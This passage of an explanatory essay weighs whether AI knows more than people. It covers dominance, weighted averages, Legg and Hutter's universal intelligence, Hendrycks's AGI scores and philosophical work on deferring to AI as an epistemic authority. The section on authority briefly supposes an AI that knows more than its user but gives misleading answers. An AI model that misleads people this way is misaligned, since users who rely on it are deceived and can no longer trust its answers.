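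The number of attempts also matters. If 1,000 AI systems each predict ten coin tosses, at least one will probably get all ten right by chance. People who looked only at that system might think it could foresee the future. Asking it to predict ten more tosses would test this.

Testing an AI's predictions is least useful for claims about the distant future. If an AI predicts a new drug's effects on people over fifty years, nobody can check the prediction directly until those years have passed. Researchers can test the AI on effects that appear within a year, or on drugs that people have already taken for decades. Success on those tests would be a reason to take the fifty-year prediction seriously, but it would be weaker evidence than a proof or a trial, because an AI that correctly predicts a drug's effects over one year may still be wrong about its long-term effects.

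## Combining the results into one verdict

An AI may recall more than a person and reason better, yet be worse at practical tasks. Suppose an AI and a doctor take three tests, each marked out of 100:

| | Recall | Reasoning | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| Doctor | 30 | 60 | 80 |

To decide which of them knows more overall, we could require the winner to be never worse and sometimes better, or we could compare their averages across the three scores.

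### Never worse and sometimes better

Game theorists call the stricter rule dominance. The AI dominates the doctor if it scores at least as high on every test and higher on at least one. Here it doesn't, because the doctor is better at practical tasks. The doctor doesn't dominate the AI either, so this rule gives no winner.

Dominance has the advantage that nobody has to decide how important each test is. An AI that dominates the doctor will have a higher average than the doctor under any weighting that gives every test some weight. If an AI is behind on even one test, someone can put the doctor ahead by giving that test enough weight.

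But dominance is very hard to achieve on a long list of tests. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of matching or beating a doctor in each of 100 subjects, and the results are independent. Its chance of matching or beating the doctor in all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Someone who wants to deny that an AI dominates people can therefore keep dividing subjects into smaller ones until the AI loses in one of them.

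An AI that dominates the doctor on scores may still not know everything she knows, since she may have earned some of her points on questions the AI missed.

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, uses a rule of this kind to define superhuman AI. The definition is about games, which in game theory include any situation where the outcome for each party depends on what both of them do. A general-purpose AI is superhuman if it meets three conditions:

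1. It outperforms a representative human in at least one game.
2. The human does not outperform it in any game.
3. In no game do experts judge its strategy to be below average for humans.

A player outperforms an opponent if it has a higher expected payoff, no matter how many games they play. The players swap roles after each game so that, in chess for example, neither always plays white.

The third condition matters in games where both players can gain by cooperating. In one version of the centipede game, a pot starts at $2 and grows by $2 each turn. The players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and whoever stops gets $2 more than the other. A player who stops on the first turn gets $2 and leaves the other nothing, while one who stops on the tenth gets $11 and leaves the other $9.

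If the tenth turn is the last, the player moving then should stop, because continuing would pay only $10. The other player can foresee this and get $10 instead of $9 by stopping on the ninth turn. The same reasoning applies to the eighth turn, and so on back to the first, so two perfectly calculating players would stop at once. In experiments, people usually continue for a while and earn more.

Ismail uses this game to prove that no AI can meet all three conditions if the human can read its program, always chooses the best reply, and has a mind the AI can't copy and predict. An AI that stops on the first turn gets $2, much less than ordinary players get, so it fails the third condition. An AI that plans to stop on the eighth turn loses to a human who has read its program and stops on the seventh, so it fails the second. The proof also covers AIs that choose partly at random.

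The theorem shows that dominance is a strict standard, since an AI that loses one game fails it even if it wins all the others. It shows little about the AI systems people use, because the human wins by reading the AI's plans, and Ismail accepts that a superhuman AI may be possible if the human can't read them. The definition also concerns one representative human, so an AI that met it might still lose to a team.

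### Weighted averages

To take a weighted average, we multiply each score by the weight of its test and add up the results. With equal weights, the AI leads the doctor by 70 to about 57:

- AI: (90 + 80 + 40)/3 = 70
- Doctor: (30 + 60 + 80)/3 ≈ 56.7

Now suppose that skill has weight *w*, and that recall and reasoning share the rest equally. The averages are then

- AI: 85(1 − *w*) + 40*w* = 85 − 45*w*
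- Doctor: 45(1 − *w*) + 80*w* = 45 + 35*w*

They are equal when *w* is one half, so the doctor leads once skill counts for more than half of the total.

Even that threshold depends on how we divide the remaining weight. If recall gets no weight, the doctor leads once skill gets more than a third, but if reasoning gets no weight, skill needs more than 60%. So two people could agree to give skill 40% and still disagree about who knows more.

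The weights should depend on the purpose of the comparison. A patient with a broken wrist should give skill nearly all the weight. Hinton's claim was mostly about recall, so the other two scores matter little there. But if someone says that AI knows more than people without giving a purpose, we have no way to find the right weights.

Equal weights don't solve the problem, because the result also depends on how hard each test is. Suppose the recall test has 100 questions and the examiner adds 200 easy ones that both sides get right. The AI now scores 290 out of 300, or 96.7%, and the doctor 230 out of 300, or 76.7%. The AI's lead on recall has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 20, and the equally weighted averages are now tied at 72.2%, even though neither side's knowledge has changed.

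We could avoid this by ranking each score against other people's scores, since questions that everyone can answer don't change the ranking. But then the result would depend on which people we chose.

### Weighting by simplicity

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to find weights that don't depend on anyone's purposes. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the intelligence of any person, animal or machine as its average performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones:

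Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all *μ* in *E*

The terms are:

- ***π*:** the agent whose intelligence we want to measure, such as an AI or a doctor.
- ***μ*:** an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. It could be a game of chess or a simulated hospital.
- ***E*:** the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is limited.
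- ***V*(*π*, *μ*):** the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- ***K*(*μ*):** the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- **2^(−*K*(*μ*)):** the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.
- **Υ(*π*):** the agent's universal intelligence.

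*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that some environments have to count more than others because there are infinitely many of them. If they all had the same weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity. Giving more weight to simple environments makes the total finite.

However, the length of a program depends on the language we write it in. Legg and Hutter measure it on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another such machine changes program lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, which matters little for very complex environments. But adding 10 bits to an environment's program divides that environment's weight by 1,024.

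Suppose there are only two environments, chess and diagnosis. The AI earns 0.9 at chess and 0.4 at diagnosis, while the doctor earns 0.4 and 0.8. On one machine, the chess program is 2 bits shorter, so chess has four times the weight. On another, perhaps one with medical terms built in, the diagnosis program is 2 bits shorter.

| | AI | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Chess has four times the weight | 0.80 | 0.48 |
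| Diagnosis has four times the weight | 0.50 | 0.72 |

So the choice of reference machine can decide who wins. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Legg and Hutter suggested choosing the machine by some rule, such as fewest internal states. This would stop people from picking a machine that favours their side, but it doesn't show that the simplest machine gives the right weights. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

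*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. Hinton thinks a sentence carries about 100 bits. Nobody could describe a hospital in so few bits, so a doctor's medical ability would hardly affect her score.

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence without referring to humans. Their measure is closer to what Musk means by "smarter" than to what Hinton means by "knows more", because an agent earns reward for acting well and none for facts it never uses. But people can't use the measure to settle a dispute about either claim until they agree on a reference machine and accept giving the simplest environments the most weight.

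### Ten equal abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its list of abilities from psychology. It divides human cognition into ten broad abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to go together. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that matches a well-educated adult on all of them scores 100%. In October 2025, the results were:

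| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are long out of date. AI systems have since become much better at ARC-AGI-2, one of a series of puzzles that Hendrycks and colleagues class under on-the-spot reasoning, so current models would probably score higher on at least that ability.

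GPT-4 got 8 points out of 10 for general knowledge, though Hinton thought it knew hundreds of times more than any person. Both judgments can be right, because the test covers only what most well-educated people know. A model that knew a million obscure facts about parasites would get no points for them. The score can therefore show that an AI falls short of a person, but not that it knows more.

The limit of 10 points also stops a model from making up for a weakness with superhuman ability elsewhere. To score 100%, a model must match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities, which is the "never worse" half of dominance. Below 100%, the total depends on how much weight each ability gets. GPT-5 would score 97% if we counted only reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, but 23% if we counted only vision, speed and storing long-term memories.

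Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% while being unable to store new memories, like a doctor with amnesia who has to learn about each patient again every morning. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

"A Definition of AGI" compares the mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. If we therefore used the lowest of the ten scores as the verdict, GPT-5 would get zero. That would be too harsh for many purposes, since someone who wants a letter translated doesn't need the translator to remember it next week. For a job that lasts months, the lowest score may be more informative than the average.

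The definition leaves out physical skills and, deliberately, the combined knowledge of all well-educated people, so even a score of 100% would not show whether an AI knows more than humanity.

### All possible problems

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that AI may already be ahead of any one person if we consider every possible problem instead of a list that people have chosen. One person can learn only a small share of all subjects, and people can't simply copy their abilities into one another, but programs can, at least in theory, be combined. By 2020, AI systems could translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and write poetry. Yampolskiy concludes that if someone merged all these systems into a single agent, it would on average outperform any person across all possible problems, but "perhaps not humanity as a whole seen as a single agent".

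When Yampolskiy made this claim in 2020, nobody had built such a system. Language models have since come much closer, because a single model can now translate, write poetry, program and prove theorems. This part of the argument is therefore stronger now.

The difficulty in averaging over all possible problems is how to weight them. Yampolskiy relies on Legg's definition of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter don't weight all problems equally, and they explain why nobody could do so with infinitely many. With their weights, the result depends on the reference machine, and Yampolskiy doesn't calculate it for any machine.

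We could give equal weight to a finite set of problems, but then there may be no winner. Suppose the task is to see two coin tosses and guess the third. There are eight possible sequences of three tosses. After any two tosses, the third is heads in one sequence and tails in another, so every method of guessing is right in exactly four of the eight. Someone who looks for patterns does no better than someone who always says "heads". The No Free Lunch theorems generalise this result, showing that all methods of a certain kind do equally well on average over every possible problem.

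Yampolskiy replies that the theorems wouldn't apply to an AI that could choose among many methods. But a rule for choosing a method is itself part of a method. In the coin example, an AI that switches between guessing rules is still right in four of the eight sequences. Choosing helps only if some problems are more common than others, as they are in the real world. For instance, diseases follow patterns, and a doctor who recognises those patterns does better than one who guesses.

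The average also includes a vast number of problems that nobody cares about. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment from LeCun, in which someone cuts a person's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. LeCun thinks the brain could never learn to see as well as before, even if this happened in infancy. A suitable program could put the signals back in order. If every possible order counts as a separate problem, then in this example alone computers do better than people on more problems than there are atoms in the universe. Similarly, Zachary could accumulate truths about Edinburgh by listing things the city is not.

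Problems like this also cast doubt on Yampolskiy's caution about humanity. A billion people who can't see through a scrambled nerve are hardly better at it than one person. If such problems dominated the average, an AI that beat every person would probably beat humanity too. If we count only problems that people care about, humanity gains a great deal from its specialists. But then we have to compare the AI with people on those problems, because we can't infer the result from an argument about all possible problems.

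### What follows from knowing more

People usually want to know who knows more so they can decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defined an expert in a subject partly by comparison, as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than most people do. The expert must also know a substantial amount, not just slightly more than people who know nothing, and be able to use that knowledge to answer new questions.

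Goldman's definition applies to one subject at a time, so an overall verdict doesn't show that someone is an expert in any particular subject. With equal weights, the AI in the example leads the doctor by 70 to 57, but a patient with a broken wrist should still go to the doctor.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes expertise from epistemic authority, which depends on who is asking. A first-year medical student is not an expert, but she may be an authority on the heart for her younger brother. Lange uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition: someone is an authority for you on a subject if they are much better placed than you to find the truth about it, they are able and prepared to help you do so, and you correctly believe this about them.

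Knowing more therefore satisfies only part of the definition. A car dealer may know much more than you about a used car and still be unwilling to tell you what is wrong with it. An AI that knows more than you but gives misleading answers would fail to meet the definition for the same reason.

### When to defer to an AI

If an AI is more reliable than a doctor, it might seem that she should simply adopt its answers. Philosophers call this view preemptionism, because the authority's judgment replaces your own reasons instead of being added to them. The main argument for it is about track records. Suppose the AI and the doctor diagnose the same 100 patients:

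| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 75 |
| Only the AI is right | 15 |
| Only the doctor is right | 5 |
| Both are wrong | 5 |

The AI is right about 90 patients and the doctor about 80. If she always follows the AI, she will be right about 90 patients. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she will average 85. So a compromise can be worse than always following the AI.

But she can do better still if she can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose she overrules it in six of the 20 cases where exactly one of them is right, and she is right in four of those six. She gains four correct diagnoses and loses two, for a total of 92. Lange rejects preemptionism in favour of a view that leaves room for this. By default, people should defer to an AI that has proved reliable, but they should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

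- The question is outside the subjects in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the AI has probably not considered.

The last exception often applies to a doctor who has examined the patient. She can also tell the AI what she found and ask again, as Lange suggests. She then has less reason to overrule it.

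The advantage of this view depends on how well people choose the exceptions. The doctor was right in only five of those 20 disagreements, so if she overruled the AI whenever she felt confident, she could easily end up with fewer than 90 correct diagnoses. Lange argues that keeping her involved also preserves her skills, which she may need if the AI fails. Preserving them may justify a few errors in training, but a patient might reasonably prefer the approach that gets 90 diagnoses right.

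Lange thinks some AI systems could be authorities but few current ones meet the requirements, which include sustained accuracy and a way for users to notice errors. Some of the paper's supporting observations are out of date. It cites a 2024 report that AI struggled with competition-level mathematics, but AI systems got full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad two years later. It also says AI shows no hesitation or self-doubt, but some current models usually decline to answer factual questions they would get wrong. The four exceptions don't depend on these observations and would apply even to a much better AI.

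### Whether an AI can be an expert

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue that accuracy doesn't make an AI an expert. They say expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, and intellectual abilities that these systems do not show. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the person who has it. A doctor who understands measles can explain why the rash appears and what to expect if the patient also has another illness. A chart that matches symptoms to diseases might give the same diagnosis, but we wouldn't call it an expert.

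The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* says the denial also covers language models, and that AI can have only weak authority, and only in some contexts.

Lange, who doesn't discuss this paper, takes the opposite approach to authority. Some philosophers say that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons, which would rule out AI if it has no beliefs. Lange finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject those definitions. This will persuade people who share the intuition, but those who see AI as an instrument will say that we rely on it as we rely on a thermometer, without treating it as an authority.

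In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a different critic, the philosopher Boisseau. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Boisseau disputes the idea that we should trust AI systems as blindly as laypeople trust human experts just because both are hard to see into. Majszak and Sartori answer that the comparison was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think AI may be a new kind of case that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

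Their first point would be compatible with much of Ferrario, Facchini and Termine's position, since an AI could lack expertise and still deserve trust on some questions. The remaining dispute is about how much authority an AI can have without understanding. In Lange's view, reliability in a subject can be enough for strong deference by default.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes a way to avoid the dispute. Bell assumes that current AI systems have no mental states, and so can't literally testify or be authorities, but suggests treating them as if they were human witnesses when this helps answer a practical question. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a program that reads X-rays can ask what it would ask about a new radiologist, such as how often the program has been right and on which patients. It would also have to allow for differences, such as that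 a radiologist who misread an X-ray might notice the mistake from the patient's later symptoms, while the program may never receive that information.

Whether the objection about understanding still holds depends on what "understanding" means. If it means being able to explain an answer, apply it to new cases and say what would change if the facts were different, then examiners can test for it, and results from 2024 may not apply to current models. Current models do much better at new problems than those models did, and at least one AI proof contains an idea that astonished experts. An explanation alone is weaker evidence. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that we normally take a fluent explanation as a sign of understanding, but it is unclear whether we can do so for language models. An examiner could change one fact about a patient and check whether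 the AI's diagnosis and explanation both change in the right way.

If understanding requires a particular kind of inner process, better results won't settle whether an AI understands. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models' answers are often indistinguishable from human judgments, but that the process that generates them is not judgment. This argument is about how the models work, so it applies equally to a model that is always right and one that is often wrong. It gives a patient little reason to prefer a doctor to a more accurate AI, unless the missing process makes the AI more likely to fail in cases that nobody has tested.

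Ferrario, Facchini and Termine allow that a person who makes good use of an AI can form an expert together with it. In the example of the 100 diagnoses, a doctor who raises the number of correct diagnoses from 90 to 92 contributes something the AI lacks, so it makes sense to credit the pair. If the AI improves until she is usually wrong when she overrules it, the pair will be less accurate than the AI alone, and it will be hard to argue that the pair is an expert because of her.
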